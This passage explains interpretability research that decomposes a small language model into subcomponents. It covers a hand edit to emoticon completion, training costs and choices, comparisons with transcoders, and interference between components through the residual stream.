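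The researchers also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked but had some effect on other text. An ordinary fine-tuning method did better on both counts when it had 947 examples. With only ten, it did better on nearby text but had larger effects elsewhere. The researchers chose emoticons because only a small number of the model's subcomponents were devoted to them, so the experiment is a favourable case for this kind of edit.

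### Cost, training choices and interference

The decomposed model is only about half the size of GPT-2 small, and the researchers expect to need more efficient training and better adversaries for larger models. The result also depends on choices that nobody yet knows how to make well. Training combines five penalties, and there is no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. A single importance cutoff hides that some subcomponents matter a little. The researchers also did not carefully tune the procedure that groups subcomponents into larger components.

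One result suggests that the pieces aren't entirely a product of these choices. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders with more features tend to split broad features into narrower ones. The decomposition also reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

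Dividing a model into new units doesn't remove interference between its parts either. Thousands of subcomponents still communicate through a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so they have virtual weights between them, as transcoder features do, and many of their directions must overlap. The Goodfire researchers expect superposition to cause interactions beyond the ones that matter. They filter the connections in their diagrams of individual predictions by importance on the given text, so the diagrams don't provide a fixed set of connections that holds for every text.

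The training rewards having few active subcomponents but doesn't directly reward having few connections between them. The 205 subcomponents that matter on an average token could form about 21,000 pairs. A preliminary analysis suggests that subcomponents in the MLPs interact more simply than they might have, but the researchers call this far from definitive.
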